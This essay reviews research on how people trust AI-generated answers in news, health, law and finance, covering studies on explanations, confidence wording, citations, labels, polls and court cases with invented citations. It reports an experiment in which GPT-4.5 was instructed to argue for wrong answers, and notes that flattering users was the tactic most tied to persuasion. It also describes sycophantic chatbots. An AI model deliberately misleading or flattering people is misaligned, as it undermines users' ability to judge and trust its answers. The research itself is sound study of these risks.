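AI news summaries contain many errors that readers could notice. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries by the AI features of three web browsers. On average, the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary. If unsupported sentences occurred independently, only about 39% of five-sentence summaries would have none. Not all unsupported sentences are false, since they include claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts.

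Some researchers do ask people to judge summaries, but under conditions that most readers don't have. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), three evaluators with graduate training could see the source article while they compared 50 pairs of summaries, whereas most people read a summary instead of the article.

The best available clue comes from newsroom staff, who used an AI tool to turn articles into short videos in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025). An editor found 15 major errors in the videos. The AI had introduced 11 of them, and the staff had accepted and filmed them. The staff had a professional reason to check the text, so casual readers are probably not much better at catching such mistakes. But we can't calculate a detection rate, because the count excludes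 errors the staff noticed and fixed.

### Four wrong answers in a row

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions about physics, probability, logic and facts to test whether people learn to judge a chatbot by using it. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students, for the wrong answer every time with others, and for the right answer half the time with the rest. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

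In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student's original answer, and Jones and colleagues recorded how often the student switched. The second experiment was the same, except that the students never learned the correct answers. Both experiments ended with a question the student felt unsure about. A third experiment, with 420 students, ended with the question each student felt most confident about among those they had answered correctly, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer.

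| Last question | Learned the correct answers? | Switched after four right arguments | Switched after four wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers relied much less on a model that had misled them. Without that feedback, four wrong arguments in a row made no clear difference to how much students relied on the model. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance, but nearly half of the students gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of.

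Without feedback, students in the second experiment rated the always-wrong model as making more errors than the always-right one, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. A survey of these students would therefore have found some awareness that the always-wrong model was unreliable, but they followed it just as often as the always-right one.

People had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, which were about questions students felt sure of, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This 27-point gap was much larger than in the medical or used-car experiments, but it disappeared on questions the students were unsure about. This is a problem for chatbot users, who mostly ask about things they don't already know.

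However, these results don't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because the researchers had instructed the model to persuade and allowed it to make things up. The questions were also hard, and the students got only 49% right on their own. Following the model was therefore reasonable unless they had evidence against it, which the experiments show people don't easily find by themselves.

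Outside a laboratory, people often don't find out whether an AI's answer was right. A patient may recover despite bad advice. An investor may wait years for a result that depends mostly on the market. A tenant who loses a case may never know whether the cause was the chatbot's advice, the judge or the facts.

Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't necessarily help people tell whether the answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured separately how often people accepted correct and incorrect AI answers. People who saw the model's reasoning, or an explanation in favor of its answer, accepted about three-quarters of the correct answers. But only explanations that argued both for and against the answer helped people accept more correct answers and reject more incorrect ones.

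### The same answer with a different name on it

The evidence so far suggests that people accept bad answers from AI too readily. Other experiments seem to suggest the opposite, because people rate good answers lower when they think an AI wrote them.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same medical advice on subjects such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. They told some that a doctor had written it, others that an AI had, and the rest that a doctor and an AI had worked together. A doctor had checked every answer for accuracy.

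People rated the advice as less reliable when they thought an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. The effect was small. In the first of the two studies, a randomly chosen person who saw the "doctor" label would give a higher reliability rating than one who saw the "AI" label about 58% of the time. People in the second study were also less willing to follow the supposed AI advice. But they were about as likely to save a link to the service that had supposedly produced it: 18.5% did so for the AI and 19.3% for the doctor.

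Mentioning AI can also lower people's opinion of a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors described as using AI as less competent and less trustworthy than doctors whose description didn't mention it, even if the doctor used AI only for administration. Average trustworthiness was 3.88 out of 5 when AI wasn't mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it was.

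Labels don't always matter this much. In the legal experiments, people rated ChatGPT's advice about the same whether or not they knew its source, but they rated the lawyers' advice higher when they knew who had written it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 US adults to rate financial advice. They kept the recommendation the same and varied the writing style and the label independently. An expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable, but style had broader effects on how people judged the advice.

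Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label most clearly. They used answers to patients' questions on Reddit, some by doctors and some by ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one answer with a label that could be true or false. These are their average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

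| | Label: doctor | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answer by a chatbot | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Answer by a doctor | 3.12 | 2.76 |

People trusted the chatbot's answers more than the doctors' even when both were correctly labeled. The chatbot's text raised trust by 0.82 points whatever the label, which more than offset the 0.36 points by which the chatbot label lowered trust, regardless of who wrote the answer.

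The exact figures may be unreliable. The doctors were again from a forum, and trained coders found that their replies seemed more rushed. Ruben and colleagues also left out more than 1,000 recruits, including those who misidentified the supposed author. About twice as many people remained in the doctor-label groups as in the chatbot-label groups. If people who found the chatbot label hard to believe were more likely to drop out, the experiment may have mismeasured the label's effect.

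### Too much trust and too little at once

People had mixed reactions to computer advice long before ChatGPT. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion," in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than a human. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* says that people who do this miss out on accurate recommendations. In 2019 Logg and colleagues found the reverse, "algorithm appreciation." According to Schneiders and colleagues, people in that research followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm, both in estimating numbers and in forecasting events or romantic attraction.

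The difference probably depends partly on whether people have seen the algorithm fail. Jones and colleagues found signs of this in a fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers and told people the correct answer after each conversation. When GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, before they knew anything about its record, it persuaded them 83% of the time. It persuaded them 90% of the time after four correct arguments, but 55% after being right only half the time. Human advisers persuaded people 50% of the time at the start, 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. People held mistakes against the AI more than against human advisers, but they had to learn about the mistakes first.

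AI labels, by contrast, can lower trust without giving people any information about a particular answer. If an AI gave 100 medical answers, 80 of them accurate, and people accepted them at the rates in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, they would accept 76 of the accurate answers and about 17 of the 20 inaccurate ones. If a label then lowered both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, people would reject two more inaccurate answers but also eight more accurate ones. They would still accept about 15 of the 20 inaccurate answers.

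Calling an answer AI-generated may lower trust mainly when the trust is deserved. When Shekar and colleagues gave another 100 people answers with random labels, participants rated the accurate AI answers as less trustworthy with the "AI" label than with the "doctor" label. The labels made no clear difference for the inaccurate answers, but with only about 110 ratings for each combination of label and answer, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect there.

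This also helps explain why people can give AI poor ratings in surveys and then accept most of what it writes. Survey respondents rate "AI chatbots" without seeing an answer, while participants in blind experiments judge answers without being told whether AI wrote them. Real users see the answer and know it came from AI, and they also choose whether to ask a chatbot at all. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) found that people often prefer to hear from a human even though they rate the AI's replies as more empathetic. Similarly, someone could prefer a doctor, use a chatbot because the doctor has no appointments until next month, and find the chatbot's answer entirely convincing.

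## What moves trust besides accuracy

An AI label can lower people's trust in medical advice without making the advice less accurate. Trust can also change with an answer's length, how certain it sounds, what it links to and which mistakes the user has happened to notice, even when accuracy stays the same.

Some of these factors could make people trust AI more in medicine than in law even if it were equally accurate in both. Others vary little between fields, so they can only raise or lower trust in all of them.

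### A hundred extra words

An LLM assigns a probability to each answer it might give, and this internal confidence is a fair guide to whether the answer is right. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much users miss by not seeing the model's confidence. In two experiments, 301 people in the US read answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. They then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

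In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Steyvers calls this difference a "discrimination gap" in an announcement from UC Irvine (2025).

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This is weaker evidence of over-trust, because participants could not have known that the set was unusually hard for GPT-3.5. The researchers had picked questions from across the range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right.

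In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses gave no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure." People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong with a long explanation than with none.

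The wording also had a strong effect. People were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began with "I am sure." When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help much without a better source.

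Conversation can add to an LLM's influence. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues let some students discuss a question with an LLM and showed others only a one-line statement of its answer. The conversation was substantially more persuasive. Across their experiments, flattering the listener was the tactic most strongly correlated with successful persuasion, though this may partly reflect which listeners were easy to persuade.

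### 85% confident of what?

Chatbots could reduce the influence of wording by showing their confidence as a number, but people don't agree on what the number means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

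In the larger experiment, showing a chatbot's confidence or sources had small effects on how people rated it. These effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right.

Labels such as "high" and "low" are easier to understand, but they can still be wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each one, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time, and could then change their answer. The AI's stated confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and medium on five.

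The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when right advice sounded confident and wrong advice sounded doubtful, and by 2 points when this was reversed. Misplaced doubt seems to have done more harm than misplaced certainty. Most people who started with the right answer kept it even when wrong advice sounded confident, but those who started with a wrong answer were much more likely to keep it than to switch when right advice sounded doubtful. But each puzzle had the same confidence label for everyone, so differences between the puzzles could explain some of these results.

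People can learn to correct for an AI that overstates its confidence if they find out quickly when it's wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched colored dots move for one second, and were also shown an AI's verdict on which color had the most dots and how confident it was. The colors were tied, so only the AI's confidence was a useful clue. In each of 50 rounds, participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time, so guessing would score 50%.

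| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If the AI states a confidence of c, the person's belief v that it is right is given by

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

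Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. The person adjusts both after each round, and adjusts them more when the result is more surprising.

On average, a newcomer who saw the AI state 70% confidence would expect it to be right about 77% of the time. In the overconfident version, the AI was right only about a quarter of the time when it stated 70% confidence. By the end, most people had learned to discount the AI's stated confidence. Reversed confidence was harder to learn, and 44% of the people in that group still hadn't learned to use it by the later rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

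The whole experiment took about nine minutes. Few people will ever get 50 immediate verdicts on a chatbot's legal advice.

### Disclaimers and admitted weaknesses

A standard disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes," is the same on every answer, so it can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. It may not lower trust much either. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI that had no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. Placement made no significant difference to how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them.

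That measure is doubtful, though, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when the paragraph had no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the bold one. The "trap" in the title is the idea that disclaimers can increase trust by making an AI seem honest. The evidence for it is written comments from some participants, and Todkar, a high-school student, calls the study exploratory.

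Participants trusted the paragraphs about medicine most, rating them 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI. They were rating paragraphs about these subjects, not answers from a chatbot, so the scores don't show that people trust AI more on medicine than on finance. The medical paragraphs may have scored higher because they contained more familiar facts.

Even a warning that people notice may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that took the user's side in a personal conflict. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its measured effects on them, which included how right they thought they were and whether they thought they should apologize.

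A more specific warning might work better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. They first told one group that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's assessment. This group differed from the people given the least information in how closely their trust in individual assessments matched the AI's performance, but only on three of six measures of performance. The researchers count this as partial support for disclosing weaknesses. Disclosure had no clear effect on people's overall trust in the system.

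People's trust also matched the AI's performance no better at the end of the study than at the start, which is not surprising because they never learned which lesions were cancerous.

Ventura and colleagues also found that the set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for what they learned beforehand. They suggest that people noticed how good the predictions were, but the same pattern could appear even if nobody noticed anything. If everyone trusted the AI at 70%, people whose cases it got 70% right would look better calibrated than people whose cases it got 50% right. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, which suggests that people noticed much less than the 31% figure implies.

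### One mistake in fourteen

When people can see an AI's mistakes, their trust depends on which mistakes they see and when. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people play either a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting children. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. For most groups, the AI raised one false alarm, either mild or severe, which came first, last or at a random point.

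Every group saw an AI that was right 13 times out of 14. But average trust was 2.72 out of 5 when its one error was severe and came last, and 3.35 when the error was mild and came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

It's reasonable to trust a system less if its mistakes could kill someone, even if they are rare, but harder to justify trusting it less because the mistake came last. The evidence that timing and severity interact is fairly weak. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the interaction was no longer statistically significant, though timing and severity each still affected trust. The drop in trust after a late, severe error was significant only in the military task. But trust did not differ significantly between the two tasks overall, so the experiment doesn't establish that people react more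 strongly when the stakes are higher.

Trust may also depend on who corrects the mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot gave people false information. Some people who got the correction from the chatbot itself said this made it seem more honest. People who got it from a web page or an expert described a lasting loss of trust.

In everyday use, people who notice more errors trust AI less. YouGov asked Britons who use AI to look up facts how often they encounter hallucinations. Of those who said very or fairly often, 21% rated their trust in chatbots at 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35% of those who said rarely or never. Noticing errors may reduce trust, but people who already distrust AI may check more answers and so find more errors.

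Daily users don't fit this pattern. A third of them often notice hallucinations, compared with 23% of everyone who uses AI for facts, yet 43% of them rated their trust at 6 or more. Daily users probably notice more errors partly because they ask more questions. At the same error rate, someone who asks 20 questions a day will get about 30 times as many wrong answers as someone who asks 20 a month.

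### Links that lead nowhere

Citations increase trust even among people who don't check them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read responses from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Adding reference links raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

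People trusted an AI system's answers less when it highlighted the parts it was unsure of, even if it also highlighted parts it was sure of. They trusted answers more when told that most users had found them helpful than when told that few had. The researchers had chosen the percentages they showed people at random.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate the answers. Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without, even when the citations were taken at random from other people's questions. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted random citations less than valid ones, possibly because moving the mouse over a citation showed its web address, which could reveal that the source was unrelated to the question.

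People checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, either because they were checking answers they already doubted or because checking made them doubt the answer.

People also tend to trust an AI answer more when they trust the source it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% among people who completely trusted the cited source, about 25% among those who neither trusted nor distrusted it, and about 10% among those who completely distrusted it. The survey was for AOP, a publishers' association with an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable to AI companies. It also can't show that a source's name causes the trust, because trusting people may trust both the source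 and the AI.

If the name causes the trust, an AI company can benefit from a newspaper's reputation without having earned it. Sourcing problems were common in the European broadcasters' test, so a trusted outlet's name may appear beside something its journalists never wrote. Most readers wouldn't find out, because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026).

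### Why regular users trust AI more

Regular users may trust AI more than other people do because they trusted it from the start. They may have learned from experience that it is usually right. Or they may have received many wrong answers without noticing.

Habit may also affect trust. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people explained why they did or didn't check a chatbot's answers. Most didn't mention trust, but 31 said they distrust chatbots by default and 19 said they trust them by default. One of those 19 uses ChatGPT throughout the day and admitted trusting it "blindly."

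Li and Aral's results give some reason to doubt that experience with AI makes people more discerning. Frequent users trusted AI answers more than other people did, but adding links, whether good or bad, raised trust by about the same amount in both groups.

Unnoticed errors could have a large effect. Suppose a user counts every answer as right unless they notice a mistake. If a is the chatbot's actual accuracy and d is the share of its errors that the user notices, then its apparent accuracy is

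1 − d × (1 − a)

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user notices a quarter of its errors, it will seem right 95% of the time. The same arithmetic shows how experience could mislead people about which subjects a chatbot handles best. If it gets 90% of spreadsheet questions right and the user notices 80% of the errors, it will seem 92% accurate. If it gets only 70% of legal questions right but the user notices just 10% of the errors, it will seem 97% accurate.

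People need feedback to notice an error, and some results are much better evidence than others of whether the advice was good. Suppose an AI gives you a spreadsheet formula that you think is equally likely to be right or wrong. You paste it in and it gives a sensible total. If a correct formula would do this 95% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, the chance that the formula is correct rises from 50% to about 90%.

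Suppose the chatbot recommends a treatment for a cold, and you feel better within two weeks. If people recover that quickly 95% of the time after good advice and 90% of the time after bad advice, your recovery is very weak evidence that the advice was good. If you started out thinking there was a 50% chance it was good, recovering should raise that to only about 51%.

Many legal and financial questions are like the cold, because the outcome depends on so much besides the advice.

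But other questions in the same fields are easy to check, so the quality of feedback depends on the question as well as the field. You can find a savings rate on the bank's website, a drug's dose on the leaflet and a court decision in a database. In news, anyone who follows an election will soon notice if a chatbot names the wrong winner, but few readers would notice that it had misquoted a minister.

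Where people get no feedback, they may rely on what they have seen a chatbot do elsewhere. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how people form beliefs about what a model can do. We might assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar also constructs sentences well, and people generalize about LLMs in a similar way. Someone who has watched a chatbot fix dozens of spreadsheets may therefore assume that it also knows tenancy law, though skill with spreadsheets is little evidence of legal knowledge.

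### Which causes could separate the fields

A factor can explain why trust differs between medicine, law, finance and news only if the factor itself differs between them. Long answers, a confident tone, flattery and the appeal of conversation mostly come from the product. A chatbot that writes long, confident answers about tax will probably do the same about headaches, so these features are more likely to raise trust in all four fields than to create differences between them. A general disclaimer, if it has any effect, would probably lower trust in all four.

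The stakes differ between fields, which may explain the skepticism about medical answers in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Institutions' reputations differ too, and can affect trust in both the AI and the sources it cites.

Some differences in trust between topics have little to do with AI. Across all versions of Li and Aral's experiment, including the one with ordinary search results, people trusted information about climate change most and information about gun control least. Researchers who survey people only about chatbots could mistake this kind of difference for an opinion about AI.

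The effect of citations also varied by subject. Links raised trust in answers about inflation and police oversight, but had no significant effect on trust in answers about vaccines or gun control. The researchers don't establish why, and with nine questions it's hard to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the particular answer.

Feedback could also make trust in AI differ between fields. As in the spreadsheet example, it could do so in the wrong direction, so that people trust AI most where its errors are hardest to notice. The British survey gives little sign of this, since people seemed to have much the same opinion of chatbots on law as on health. A new survey could test the idea directly by asking people how often, in each subject, they had found out whether a chatbot's answer was right.

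## What people do with AI answers in real life

If stated trust predicted behavior, people who distrust AI would ignore or check its answers, and people who trust it would act on them. Polls about what people did in the past week or year, and court records of AI mistakes that someone caught, give some idea of whether this happens.

In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 US adults how they had used AI in the previous seven days. It found that 28% had used a chatbot for information about a medical symptom or medication, 21% about money or taxes, and 21% about a legal question. About a quarter had acted on an AI answer, on any topic, without checking it elsewhere. Yet only 16% trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

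So at least 9% of adults acted on an unchecked answer without trusting AI a lot. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because when a wrong answer would only ruin a shirt, even someone who trusts AI only a little can follow its advice on removing a stain.

### Heavy users check more and still act on unchecked answers

Of the 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day, 58% had acted on its advice in the past week without checking it. The overall figure implies that about 30% of less frequent chatbot users had done the same.

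Heavy users are also more likely to say they always check AI answers against another source (about 34%, compared with 15% of all adults). Both results can be true, because the question about the past week counts how many people acted on an unchecked answer, not how often they did. Someone who acts on five AI answers a day and checks 95% of them has an 83% chance of acting on at least one unchecked answer in a week. The 58% figure therefore doesn't show how likely heavy users are to check any particular answer.

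About half of adults who have used a chatbot say they check its answers always or most of the time. The Washington AI Network understates this when it concludes that fewer than a third of users check consistently. It adds the 15% who always check to the 18% who check most of the time, but those are percentages of all adults, including the third who have never used a chatbot.

Even so, people may overstate how much they check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey of researchers in which 87% claimed to always verify citations from AI, but 42% copied reference details without checking. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers, which are hard to reconcile.

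### Two different 42 percents

KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026. In the past year, 29% had used AI for information or advice about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who asked about mental health followed up with a mental health professional.

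Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among people under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health, and nearly six in ten of those who asked (21% of the age group) had not followed up.

People who don't see a doctor after using AI aren't necessarily relying on it too much. Many used it to look up general information or understand a test result, and may have had no reason to see a doctor afterward. Others, about 16% of all adults, wanted help deciding whether to seek care, which is riskier. The follow-up figures combine all these uses, and some people who did see a doctor may already have had an appointment. Gallup found clearer evidence of reliance when 14% of recent users said AI's advice had led them to skip a visit.

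### Using AI without trusting it

People who use AI tend to trust it more than those who don't. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Still, about three in ten users, or 9% of all adults, had used it without trusting it that much.

People's reasons for using AI for health may have little to do with accuracy. Among people who had used it for physical or mental health, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted quick information or support. About 19% said they couldn't afford to see a provider (29% among users under 30), and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment (38% among users under 30). Only 18% of all users said a major reason was that AI's information was as reliable as a provider's.

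Someone who can't afford a doctor may have to choose between an AI answer they half trust and no answer. If doctors' fees rose, more people would probably rely on AI even if nobody trusted it more. In finance, 21% of Americans asked a chatbot about money or taxes in a single week, although Gallup found that only 3% have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

People also enter personal medical information into AI tools despite worrying about its privacy. Of those who had done so, 65% told KFF they were concerned.

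In a second poll, in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Among these regular users, 69% were confident they could tell whether health information from AI was true. This is worrying because people who expect to spot a bad answer have less reason to check it, and in the experiments on medical answers, people called most of the inaccurate ones valid.

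KFF suggests that this confidence may explain why few users of social media and AI verify what they find. However, it gives no figures on how often AI users check. Its figures cover only people who get health information from social media, 36% of whom follow up with a doctor every time or most of the time.

### Four percent of everyone

Across 27 markets, 4% of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% figure does not necessarily mean that 96% of chatbot users rarely look at the sources.

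But the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% use chatbots for news. Roughly four in ten of those users say they always or often click through. Much of the gap between chatbots and search exists because far fewer people use chatbots for news.

Some users seem to click through out of doubt. Chatbot users who click through are less likely than search users to want more detail (51% versus 59%) and more likely to want to verify the news or find out about its source.

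The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click or give the answer that makes them look good. Ding and colleagues recorded what participants did and found that they rarely checked citations. Those participants weren't necessarily reading news, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some reason to think the four-in-ten figure is too high.

### Invented cases in court

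Court filings are one of the few places where people's reliance on AI leaves a public record. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check each citation, and when a cited case turns out not to exist, the judge may write about it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects court decisions from around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*. In most of them, the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, and in a few, someone alleged AI use but the court didn't confirm it. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

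Most recorded court cases involving AI hallucinations involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded a database of these cases on October 12 and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, cautions that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

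People without lawyers are less likely to catch a false citation. Many don't know that AI can invent cases, and they lack access to the commercial databases that lawyers use, as *Who Checks the Citations?* points out. They may also have little choice but to use AI. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analyzed the database for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, found it "no wonder" that they depend on cheap AI when most people can't afford a lawyer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Money may matter among lawyers too, since the 114 lawyer cases that Stanford CIS examined overwhelmingly involved solo practitioners or small firms.

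Some lawyers don't check AI answers, even though they have the training to do it. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. The lawyer had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief, failed to verify it, and was not forthcoming when the judges asked for an explanation. This is evidence that the lawyer relied on AI, regardless of how much trust in it the lawyer would have reported in a survey.

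In other cases, it is less clear whether AI caused the error. In the fall of 2026, England's High Court considered a prosecutor's written decision that referred three times to a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*. The prosecutor said the citation was an error for a 2009 case with a similar name. The judges called this "unsatisfactory" but decided that it didn't affect the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The prosecution service had admitted in July to citing cases invented by AI, but this time the court didn't explain where the citation came from. Lawyers also got case names wrong before ChatGPT existed, so this error may not have come from AI.

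### Why the count gives no error rate

A database of court filings that cite invented cases can't show how carefully people check AI drafts, because the number of entries also depends on how many invented cases the courts notice. Suppose 10,000 AI drafts each contain an invented case. If the people filing them catch 9,000 and the courts notice the rest, the database will have 1,000 entries. It will also have 1,000 entries if the people filing them catch none and the courts notice one in ten.

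The number of court cases involving false AI citations can rise even while AI improves. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, reports that American cases in Charlotin's database rose nearly fiftyfold, from 11 in 2023 to 524 in 2025. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, tested successive versions of free ChatGPT with the same 92 drafting requests. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 versions were false, compared with 1.2% from the best GPT-4o version and 6.6% from GPT-5.1. Despite its recent rise, the error rate therefore fell by about three-quarters overall. The most likely explanation for the growth in cases is that many more people were using AI to write court documents, though courts probably also got better at noticing false citations.

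The quarterly count of cases in Charlotin's database has recently started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, but some of it may disappear as older decisions reach the database. His total grew by 150 between October 10 and Robert's article on November 23. If the figures in the article are all from about the same date, at most 117 of those added cases can be from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 must be from earlier ones.

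Less obvious mistakes could also replace the invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client didn't need to concede, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Looking up the citations would not reveal these mistakes.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates a rate from the count. Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides about 40 million US court cases since January 2023 by the more than 955 with a documented hallucination, and gets one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this leaves out errors nobody caught and includes filings written without AI. If people used AI in 1% of the cases, the rate among those would be one in 410. If courts also caught only a tenth of the errors, it would be one in 41.

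Counts of the cases differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered." The UNC librarian who compared the counts found it "somewhat chilling" that we see only the cases where someone got caught and a court reported it. Charlotin may be right that invented citations are rare, but the database can't show how many went undetected or unreported.

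Researchers can get much closer to a real rate with scientific papers, because they can check every reference rather than only those someone complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. In a smaller audit of 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences, cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, the share of papers with at least one such reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. These figures cover papers by authors who never used AI and leave out false references that authors caught before publishing.

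### Health and money leave fewer traces

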